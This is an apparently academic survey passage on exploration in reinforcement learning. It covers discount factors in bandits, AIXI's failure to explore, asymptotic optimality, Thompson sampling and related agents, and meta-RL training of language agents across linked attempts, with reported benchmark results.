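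If the true rate is 0.7, the designer loses an expected 36,000 in reward over the million steps because of the 36% chance that the agent quits within three tries. For the agent with γ = 0.99, the expected loss from quitting within eight tries is about 16,000.

But the designer can't reasonably demand certainty. Even an agent that maximises total undiscounted reward over the million steps would quit after at most 11 failures in a row at the start. If the true success rate is 0.7, the probability of 11 straight failures is about 2 in a million. For a finite deployment, the probability of a permanent mistake is therefore more informative than whether learning is complete.

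Researchers have long disagreed about which objective to use. Jacko describes one tradition, following the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which the agent must eventually identify the better option and reward along the way is secondary. In two others, the value of learning depends on the deadline or the discount factor. Villar and colleagues point out that an agent's average regret can tend to zero for every possible set of success rates only if it tries every option infinitely often. A discounted agent that settles on one option doesn't meet this condition.

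Clinical trials show why a designer may want more information than an optimal discounted agent gathers. Villar and colleagues found in simulations that bandit methods gave more patients the better treatment but severely limited the trial's statistical power, which is its ability to detect that one treatment is better. They propose assigning patients to the control treatment by ordinary randomisation and using a bandit method to allocate the rest among the experimental treatments.

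An agent may lose very little discounted value by avoiding incomplete learning. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that for any tolerance, however small, some policy achieves a discounted value within that tolerance of the optimum and still learns everything the data can reveal. At γ = 0.9, rewards after step 60 carry only 0.2% of the total weight. An agent that had settled on the 0.6 option could start testing the other one again at that point, continue at ever longer intervals for ever, and lose at most 0.011 from a discounted total of 6. Never testing again still gives a higher discounted value, but the difference is so small that the training objective barely distinguishes an agent that eventually learns the truth from one that never does.

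## Bayesian agents in environments of any kind

A bandit's payoff rates never change, and no single pull can do lasting harm. Other environments may hide part of their state, change their rules after a million steps, or contain a trap with no way out. A Bayesian agent can allow for all of these by starting with a very broad prior, but even the broadest prior doesn't ensure that the agent explores enough.

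### AIXI

AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. If the shortest program that simulates an environment is K bits long, that environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so an environment that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal to approximate or extend. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also predict their own actions.

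Because the true environment has positive weight, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The proof doesn't cover policies that the agent never follows, so AIXI may underestimate a better policy forever.

Lattimore and Hutter judge such agents by comparing them with the best policy from wherever the agent now is. Let V be the weighted average of all future rewards, using the agent's own discount weights. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does V. The agent's shortfall at a given step is the V of the best policy minus the V of its own policy. There are two standards:

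- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, the shortfall tends to 0 with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, the average shortfall over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1.

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both standards are easier to meet than they sound. They use the agent's own discount function, so an agent with γ = 0.9 can meet them while ignoring a large reward 100 steps away. They also measure its shortfall from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap where every reward is 0, its shortfall is 0 from then on, because no policy can do better from there.

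### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

In Leike's version of the proof, the agent has two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and returns it to where it started. The later a detour starts, the longer it is. A detour that starts at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the agent's discount weight remains. At γ = 0.99, that takes 459 steps for a detour starting at step 100 and 688 for one starting at step 1,000.

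Suppose AIXI took infinitely many detours. When it starts a detour at step t, its policy is worth at most 1/t, which tends to 0. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate, so the estimate at those steps also tends to 0. But AIXI gives the true environment some prior weight w, and this weight never falls below w because the environment is deterministic and AIXI's observations always agree with it. AIXI therefore always estimates that staying forever is worth at least w/2. It would estimate that late detours are worth less than that and would not take them, so it can take only finitely many.

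A second environment is identical until after that last detour, when exploring starts to give a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it collects 1/2 per step forever, which is 1/2 less than it could get by exploring. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

AIXI's prior includes the second environment, but with too little weight to justify another detour. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to this change ever happening, and considers early steps more likely than late ones. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it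 raises V from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if a test at step 100 fails, the agent assigns a probability of only 1/103 to any later change. Another test would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tests again.

A longer horizon postpones this. The odds against a later change are 102 to 1 and the known reward is 1/2, so by the earlier formula for one untested option, another test is worthwhile only if the effective horizon exceeds 102 steps. After a failed test at step 1,000, the horizon must exceed 1,002 steps. Each failure makes the agent more confident that no change is coming, so every fixed horizon eventually becomes too short. Under power discounting, the horizon grows as fast as this confidence. After a failed test at step k, the agent has to wait only until shortly after step 2k for testing again to become better than never testing again, so it never stops testing permanently.

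Orseau's detours defeat even that agent, because they lengthen along with its horizon.

### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI can behave under an unlucky choice of prior. The weight 2⁻ᴷ depends on the language the programs are written in, and no language is the obvious choice. Every computable environment has a positive weight whichever language is chosen.

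Their "dogmatic prior" can keep AIXI on almost any policy, such as doing nothing. It combines AIXI's ordinary beliefs with one more environment, which behaves exactly as those beliefs predict while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. This environment has a weight of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary beliefs have a weight of ε/(1+ε), or about 99% and 1% when ε = 0.01.

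While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change these weights. Departing from the policy has a 99% chance of ending all reward, so its value is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01, even if another policy would earn 1 at every step.

A program that only predicts a sequence recovers from a bad prior of this kind because it receives the same data whatever its prior. If the sequence is deterministic and computable, changing the language used to define the prior adds at most a fixed number of prediction errors. AIXI has to choose actions that gather the data it needs to correct its prior, and under the dogmatic prior it never takes those actions.

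The results are stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to rewards after step m. For any computable policy, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life. Only finitely many histories are possible within m steps, so ε can be smaller than the policy's expected value after every one of them. If the agent instead discounts rewards over an unlimited future, a suitable prior can still make it follow the policy for any finite number of steps.

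Another construction, the "indifference prior", makes every policy optimal. Suppose the agent has two actions, and before each of the first m steps the environment secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Whichever action the agent picks, each is equally likely to be carried out. The agent's choices therefore have no effect on its expected reward, and learning how one toss came out doesn't help with the next. The prior has to be designed for a particular m, and the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases while the prior stays the same. Leike and Hutter call the choice of language behind the prior unnatural.

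### How much of the blame lies with the horizon

Under the dogmatic prior, a longer horizon makes no difference. A 99% chance of earning nothing forever is as bad for an agent that looks a million steps ahead as for one that looks ten steps ahead. A designer who shared the agent's beliefs wouldn't explore either, so the failure to explore is due entirely to the prior.

In the example by Cohen and colleagues, the agent's beliefs are reasonable, but how long it keeps testing depends heavily on its horizon. A designer with the same beliefs and a million steps left would keep testing long after an agent with γ = 0.9 had stopped.

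Orseau's result holds for every prior that covers all computable environments and for every computable discount function, so it doesn't depend on a particular choice of either. Whatever the agent's horizon, a class this broad includes an environment where exploring takes too long to be worthwhile within that horizon.

Leike recounts a theorem by Hutter about a narrower class of environments, ergodic finite Markov decision processes. In these environments, the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. A Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal there if its effective horizon grows without limit. The agent needs a fixed number of steps to explore the environment to a given level of confidence, and this number eventually becomes a negligible part of the horizon. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent, because punishments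 can be long, though not permanent, and only an agent with a long enough horizon will risk them.

### A horizon that grows too fast

Lattimore and Hutter found that a growing horizon can be a worse choice than a fixed one. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, some policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting, but no policy is under the power-discounting weights 1/(k(k+1)), which make the horizon grow in proportion to age.

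For the negative result, suppose that action A always gives a reward of 1/2 and action B gives 1/4. A weakly optimal agent has to choose A nearly all the time. It may try B occasionally, but it can't have infinitely many blocks in which it chooses B at every step from some t to 2t. Its shortfall is more than 1/16 during the first half of each such block, and that half makes up a quarter of the steps up to 2t. Its average shortfall would therefore be above 1/64 at the end of every block, so the average would not converge to 0.

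So after some step T, the agent never again chooses B for a whole block from t to 2t. We can then change the environment after step T so that completing such a block makes B give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never completes one, so it never detects the change. Its V is at most 1/2, while always choosing B is worth at least 5/8, so its shortfall is at least 1/8 forever.

The argument works because an agent of age t under power discounting puts half its weight on rewards after step 2t. It cares about a prize that takes as long to reach as it has already lived, and repeatedly checking for such prizes would take up a fixed share of its life. An agent with a fixed γ has a shorter horizon, and it passes partly because the test is easier under its own objective. It gives almost no weight to a prize that far away, so missing one hardly counts as a shortfall.

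Raising γ with age worked well for bandits because every pull of an untested arm gives some information. Here the agent may learn nothing until it completes the whole block.

The weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step k, with probability 1/k, it also starts a burst of random actions lasting log k steps. The bursts take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps on average, so they reduce reward very little. But they continue indefinitely and get longer, so with probability 1 the agent eventually tries every sequence of actions that would expose an important error in its model.

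The guarantee can take a very long time to apply. With γ = 0.99, the proof relies on the agent choosing the right action about 368 times in a row to rule out an average shortfall of 0.1, and the bursts become that long only after more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The policy is also incomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy can have the same guarantee. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that predicts the policy's next action and rewards only other actions.

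They also prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. Leike stresses that these impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies, which always take the same action after the same history. An agent that picks actions partly at random can do better.

### Exploring for a whole horizon at a time

Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire ε-effective horizon. This horizon is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the discount weight. Suppose a prize lies behind a door at the end of a corridor that takes a whole horizon to walk, and the door opens at some unknown time. The agent can't learn whether the door is open without walking the whole corridor, and if it stops checking, it may miss the door opening later. It doesn't need to explore further ahead,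 because rewards beyond the horizon can change V by at most ε.

Isolated random actions almost never take an agent to the end of such a corridor. An ε-greedy agent that has two actions and acts at random 10% of the time takes the less favoured action on 5% of steps. Its chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in 10 trillion.

Thompson sampling solves this by acting on one hypothesis at a time. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits. In Leike's version for general environments, the agent

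1. draws one environment at random from its posterior, so that a hypothesis with a probability of 1% has a 1% chance of being drawn;
2. follows the best policy for that environment for one ε-effective horizon;
3. updates its beliefs and draws again, with a smaller ε as it gets older.

When the agent draws a hypothesis that overestimates what it can earn and acts on it, the rewards fall short and the hypothesis loses weight. Acting on a hypothesis that underestimates what it can earn may not reveal the error. But the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or something similar, and the better rewards that follow reduce the weight of the pessimistic hypotheses. Leike proves that the expected shortfall tends to 0 in every environment of the class. The theorem places no limit on how fast the horizon grows. The agent explores for a whole horizon with ever smaller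 probability, so its expected shortfall at any late step is small, even if it never stops exploring.

The method works at discount factors for which a Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't explore. In the earlier choice between a known reward of 0.9 and an untested option with a 1% chance of always giving 1, the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 never tries the option. A Thompson sampler that keeps each hypothesis for 459 steps tries it after about 45,000 steps on average. If the option is worthless, the sampler still chooses it for all 459 steps and loses about 413 in reward, although a single try would have revealed this. Over a million steps, exploring still gains the sampler about 550 in expected reward, compared with 999 for an agent that tries the option once at the start.

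BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores only when it expects to learn enough. At each step, it calculates how much information it could gain over the next effective horizon, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls towards 0 over time, it spends a whole horizon following the policy that gains the most information, regardless of reward. Otherwise, it takes one step as an ordinary Bayesian agent and checks again. In the example with the untested option, a test would yield 0.08 bits of information on average, so BayesExp runs the test as soon as the threshold falls below 0.08 bits, for any γ.

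If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so its bursts of exploration become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, each burst takes up too large a share of the agent's lifetime, as in the impossibility proof.

An agent called Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality for geometric and similar discounting. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq considers bursts of exploration of many different lengths and is more likely to start those it expects to learn more from. Its probability of exploring tends to 0 as it runs out of things to learn. Inq decides at random when to explore, so its optimality doesn't contradict the impossibility result for strong optimality.

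Xu, Dong and Van Roy use a simpler schedule in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022). Their agent acts in a finite Markov decision process that never resets. It draws a new hypothesis with probability 1−γ at every step, so it keeps each one for 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is one effective horizon. They show that if γ rises suitably with the length of the run, the expected regret over T steps is at most roughly τS√(AT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and τ the time it takes to estimate any policy's average reward accurately. The regret per step therefore tends to 0 as runs get longer.

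If the agent has only a finite list of possible environments, it can also explore through optimism. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that picks the environment on its list that would allow the highest value, and acts as if it were the true one until an observation rules it out. At any γ, this agent tries the untested option on the first step. In deterministic environments, it eventually acts optimally at every step. It falls short by more than 1% of the maximum value on at most 4.6/(1−γ) steps for each environment on the list. With 1,000 environments, this limit is about 460,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4.6 million at γ = 0.999, so a longer horizon may mean a longer period of mistakes.

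### Experiments in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile contains an invisible dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. Each move onto an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The agents can see only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. They used γ = 0.99 but planned just six steps ahead, because planning further took too much computing time.

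The AIXI-style agent, which maximises reward under its beliefs, had practically stopped exploring by about step 150. This was sensible when it knew the layout and that there was exactly one dispenser, because it had nothing more to gain after finding it. With a broader model, in which the layout and the number of dispensers were also unknown, it explored more of the maze and earned more reward. Even so, in one example on a 20 × 20 grid, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. In another example, an agent that sought only information had discovered more than 90% of its maze by step 440, but it walked away from the dispenser it had already found.

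Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI-style agent, despite its stronger guarantee. If it drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six steps away, the reward was beyond its planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful. If the hypothesis put the dispenser within six steps, the agent went there and waited, which is a slow way to search. The AIXI-style agent planned with all its hypotheses at once, so it kept moving on to tiles it hadn't visited. The gap narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had the same computing time for each action.

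These results do little to test the theorem on Thompson sampling, because the theorem requires the agent to keep each hypothesis for a whole effective horizon. In the experiments, the agent kept each one only for the length of the planner's search, so an agent with γ = 0.99 behaved as if its horizon were six steps.

### Agents that try everything

Whether an agent should explore enough to be asymptotically optimal depends on what exploration can destroy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

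The proof first shows that the agent never stops trying any computable policy, such as driving towards a cliff for 50 steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tried such a policy in that situation only five times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward for ever after a sixth try. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must therefore try again, and the same holds after any number of tries. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and its chance of surviving unlimited tries is 0.

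The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even without this assumption. The slightly weaker conclusion for weakly optimal agents is that either the event happens or opportunities to cause it stop arising regularly.

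This makes AIXI's failure to explore look more reasonable, as Cohen and colleagues point out. An agent with a dogmatic prior doesn't explore because it expects a trap. Its caution would be justified if the environment contained such a trap, and the agent can't find out whether it does without risking everything.

One reply is to require good performance in fewer environments. Lattimore and Hutter had already suggested looking for a weaker standard than asymptotic optimality. For example, if every environment in the class is ergodic, exploration can't destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumes the danger doesn't exist, and that methods designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in environments that aren't ergodic.

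The word "incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If engineers permanently fence off the stairs, a robot can no longer destroy itself by falling down them, and the theorem holds without any damage to the robot. Cohen and colleagues accept that the term doesn't suit a chess program with no means of destroying itself, but they think it suits an advanced agent in the real world, where losing every means of self-destruction would involve a great loss of other abilities.

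The theorem also gives no timescale. The random bursts in Lattimore and Hutter's policy are so rare that they would be very unlikely to produce a particular sequence of 50 actions in the first million steps, whether that sequence is dangerous or is needed to reach a prize.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. The rest of the time, it maximises expected discounted reward under its beliefs. If its effective horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of handing over control tends to 0. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal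 agents. However, Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, since it may never learn about options that the mentor doesn't try.

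## Agents trained on one attempt at a time

When an agent practises a task in episodes and training counts only the reward from the current attempt, no value of γ can extend the agent's horizon past the reset. Even at γ = 1, a discovery that helps only in the next attempt adds nothing to the training objective.

### A maze with treasures and traps

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested agents in randomly generated mazes with three goals each. Each goal has a 30% chance of being a treasure, which gives a reward of 1, and is otherwise a trap, which gives −1. The agent can see the goals from a distance, but they all look alike. It gets four attempts at the same maze, and only the first goal it reaches in each attempt counts.

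Visiting an untried goal gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But if the goal turns out to be a treasure, the agent can go back to it in every later attempt. With n attempts still to come, the visit is therefore worth

−0.4 + 0.3n,

which is 0.5 in the first attempt, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best policy is to visit one goal in the first attempt, visit another in the second if the first was a trap, and take no more risks after that. It earns an average of 0.64 over the four attempts, provided that the agent can always find a goal.

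If training counts each attempt separately, the same visit is worth −0.4 every time. The agent maximises its objective by avoiding all three goals, so it earns nothing. This is an exploration failure, because the agent would go to a treasure whose location it had learned.

In ordinary training, each attempt changes the weights of the agent's neural network, so some learning carries over to the next attempt. But these changes are small, and the objective doesn't reward the agent for experience that improves its weights. Any exploration has to come from the training algorithm, for example from random actions. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, an agent without a memory starts every attempt from the same point.

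### Counting later attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent gets several attempts at each task and usually adapts between them through memory. Its network reads a record of what happened before, while its weights stay the same. Training then adjusts the weights so that this adaptation works better across all the tasks.

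The training objective can give later attempts a weight of their own. Let δ be the cross-episode discount factor, the weight on reward in the next attempt at the same task. From step t of attempt n, the return is

G = (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … to the end of attempt n) + δRₙ₊₁ + δ²Rₙ₊₂ + …,

where Rₙ₊₁ is the discounted reward of the next attempt, counted from its own first step. With δ = 0, this is ordinary training on one attempt at a time. With δ = 1, all attempts count equally.

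Using two factors lengthens the horizon without raising γ. If a single discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step, the first reward of the next attempt would have a weight of only 0.13 at the start of a 200-step attempt. With δ = 0.6, its weight is 0.6 however many steps the current attempt has left.

In the maze, visiting a goal in the first attempt is now worth −0.4 + 0.3(δ + δ² + δ³). This is positive if δ is above about 0.65. If the agent had unlimited attempts, δ would only need to be above 0.57.

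Remembering earlier attempts can take a lot of computation. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the computation needed to attend to a history grows with the square of its length, and the history gets longer with every attempt. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by keeping only a short summary of each earlier attempt. In a maze that gave a reward only at the goal, its agent explored new regions over ten attempts and repeated fewer of its earlier paths.

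### Language agents with three linked attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the two-level objective to language models. Their method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. During the next attempt, it reads this reflection and a record of its earlier moves. Success earns a reward of 10 and ends the trial, and failure earns 0. Training also credits each reflection with the result of the attempt that follows it.

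Jiang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared the methods on three tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes two boxes onto targets and can get a box stuck for good in a corner.
- MineSweeper, in which the player has to open every safe cell on a board with three hidden mines.
- Webshop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

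GiGPO, which rewards one attempt at a time, was the strongest of the four ordinary training methods. Both GiGPO and LaMer learned from 24 attempts per task in each update, but GiGPO's attempts were all independent, while LaMer's were in eight groups of three linked attempts. LaMer's training took about twice as long because linked attempts can't run in parallel. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved within one, two and three attempts, with δ = 0.6 for LaMer.

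| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts hardly helped the agent trained with GiGPO. It had no memory of earlier attempts in this comparison, and ordinary training had made its behaviour less varied, so it often repeated the same moves. The agent trained with LaMer kept more of the original model's variety.

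On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent did worse than GiGPO's in the first attempt, so training on single attempts would favour GiGPO's policy. If we ignore discounting within an attempt, the success rates in the table imply that LaMer's policy scores higher on the two-level objective only when δ is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and 0.33 on Webshop.

LaMer doesn't always reduce early success, though. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, LaMer outperformed GiGPO from the first attempt on both tasks they tried. In one attempt, it solved 47.7% of MineSweeper boards, against 39.1% for GiGPO, and 17.6% of Sokoban puzzles, against 5.9%.

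Part of LaMer's advantage comes from its memory of earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues let GiGPO's agent also read its earlier attempts and reflections at test time, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, but fell slightly on Webshop, to 74.0%. LaMer was still 8 to 15 points ahead.

Without reflections, LaMer solved only 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, fewer than GiGPO, although it kept most of its lead on the other two tasks. This may be because the whole Sokoban board is visible, so a failed attempt shows the agent only that its plan was bad, and a reflection may help it find a better one. In MineSweeper, a record of past moves can show where a mine is, even without a reflection.

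The skill partly carried over to new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's success rates on the two new kinds were 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training.

### How much weight later attempts should get

A higher δ did not always improve LaMer's results. Of the values Jiang and colleagues tried, 0.6 gave the highest success within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while a larger value, such as 0.9, worked better on MineSweeper.

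This is surprising, because a LaMer trial ends at the first success. At δ = 1, apart from discounting within attempts, the training objective would be proportional to the success rate within three attempts, which is the score Jiang and colleagues report. An agent that maximised this objective couldn't score higher with a smaller δ. The advantage of δ = 0.6 therefore probably comes from the training process. With a larger δ, the credit for an early move depends more on what happens in later attempts, which makes it noisier.

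*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did use δ = 1. Its method, MR-Search, trains models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model answers, reflects, and then searches and answers again, without being told whether its earlier answer was right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the final answers averaged 46.0% accuracy across seven sets of questions. Setting δ to 0, while keeping the linked attempts and the reflections, reduced this to 43.8%, barely above the 43.5% of an ordinary method in the same comparison.

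This is cleaner evidence for the value of δ than LaMer's comparison with GiGPO, because only δ changed. The effect is modest, about two percentage points. The result also doesn't show that the model explored in the sense of giving up a good early answer to gain information, since it may only have collected evidence in one attempt that helped in the next.

Xiao and colleagues also tried removing the reward from the early attempts, so that only later answers counted. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a harder set of questions that require long searches, but lowered it on the other seven question sets.

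Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each attempt for its improvement on the one before. Over three attempts, the rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃,

so in total only the last attempt counts, and a poor start costs the agent nothing if it recovers. Yang and colleagues describe this as their objective, but they trained with δ = 0.6, so the terms don't fully cancel and the first attempt's own reward keeps a weight of 0.4.

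Their agent solved 40.6% of Sokoban puzzles on its first attempt and 77.3% by its last. On WebShop it solved 66.4% of tasks in one attempt and all of them within five. Final success was lower when Yang and colleagues rewarded each attempt on its own instead of rewarding improvement. A version that added up the full reward of every attempt, as LaMer does, nearly matched the original agent on ALFWorld but hardly improved between attempts on WebShop.

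The same method can train an agent to learn an opponent's habits over several games. At noughts and crosses, it reached a success rate of 67.2% against a search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO.

Independent reruns of LaMer have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%), two tasks on which Jiang and colleagues had found a clear advantage for LaMer. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) found LaMer ahead of GiGPO on all four of their tasks and at all three model sizes, but by only 1.8 to 5.5 points. Both groups used LaMer as a baseline for their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did. Yang and colleagues also let the model reason at length before acting, which Jiang and colleagues did not.

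### The cost of a detour within one attempt

Hua and colleagues wanted agents to explore within a single attempt, where γ rather than δ determines the balance between exploration and exploitation. Some of their agents operate phone or computer apps, and can open an unfamiliar page, see what is there, and go back before committing to a course of action.

Hua and colleagues told agents to explore by trying alternative actions in unfamiliar situations. They tested agents from four training methods, at three model sizes each, on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. Success fell in 8 of the 12 cases, including all three model sizes trained with LaMer.

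The paper's own method adds a reward for useful exploration. A second model estimates how much the agent's notes would help it finish the task. The added reward at each step is either the estimate for the current notes or γ² times the estimate for the notes with the newly seen page included, whichever is larger. The factor is γ² because a detour takes at least two steps, one to see the page and one to use it.

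A detour therefore raises the reward only if it multiplies the usefulness of the notes by more than 1/γ². The notes have to become at least 23% more useful at γ = 0.9 and more than four times as useful at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1, any improvement is enough.

In ALFWorld, the agents took an average of 12.4 steps per task at γ = 0.5, 22.5 at γ = 0.9 and 43.9 at γ = 1. Hua and colleagues report that a low γ removed most of the reward for exploring, so training fell back to ordinary goal-seeking. At the highest values, the agents explored too much and collected redundant information that made their final decisions worse. The researchers chose γ = 0.9 for every task.

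A high γ caused too much exploration here partly because the agent received reward for exploring as well as for the task.

### Exploration without weight on later attempts

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found behavior that looks like exploration even at δ = 0. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each available action from a record of recent actions and rewards. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. Each task lasted a random number of attempts, 30 on average, before a new one replaced it. They scaled scores so that random choice gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1.

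On a three-armed bandit with δ = 0.9, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. The agent's score fell to 0.04 when tasks lasted one attempt on average, and to −0.05 when its memory held only the last few results. An agent can't benefit from exploring if the task changes immediately or if it forgets what it found.

Setting δ to 0 made no appreciable difference on the bandit, although Rentschler and Roberts had expected it to stop the exploration too. The agent estimated only the immediate reward of each pull, but it still tried different arms early on and switched less later.

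They suggest that the network was performing "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network trained in this way normally estimates the average reward of each arm, but a transformer's output can vary almost at random with the details of a long record. If the estimates vary more when the agent knows less, choosing the arm with the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it. The agent would then explore because of errors in its estimates, even though the objective gives no value to information.

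Their evidence is that, over repeated trials of the same task, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience. However, each trial began with a different record of random actions. An agent that always chose the arm with the best average so far could produce the same pattern, because the arm with the best average often differs between short records but is usually the same across long ones. Rentschler and Roberts accept that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

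The agent was also spared some of the exploring. All the training data came from uniformly random actions, so it covered every arm, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. Before each test, the researchers filled the agent's memory with the results of more random actions. If any of these results came from the task in the test, the agent started with information that it hadn't had to explore to get.

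δ did matter in a task with several steps. Rentschler and Roberts used a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that earned 1/t when reached in t steps. The agent scored 0.408 at δ = 0 and 0.670 when they restored the weight on later attempts. With δ = 0, the agent benefits from searching an unfamiliar part of the grid only if it finds the goal in the same attempt, and arriving late earns little. With a higher δ, it can also benefit from finding quicker routes to use in later attempts.

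The score of 0.408 is still well above random choice, because an agent with a memory can return to a goal it found by luck. Even with δ restored, the agent never found the goal in some trials. In others, it found a goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

### When training gets stuck

Even an objective that counts every attempt in full may not produce exploration. Norman and Clune showed this with a bandit that has ten arms and allows 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The mean rewards of the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of them usually has a mean reward well above 0.5, about 1.5 on average.

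Norman and Clune trained an agent with RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method from 2016, to maximise its total reward over 100 pulls of a multi-armed bandit. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. The five runs averaged 56.1. Their own method, First-Explore, earned 127.7, and ordinary Thompson sampling earned 123.3.

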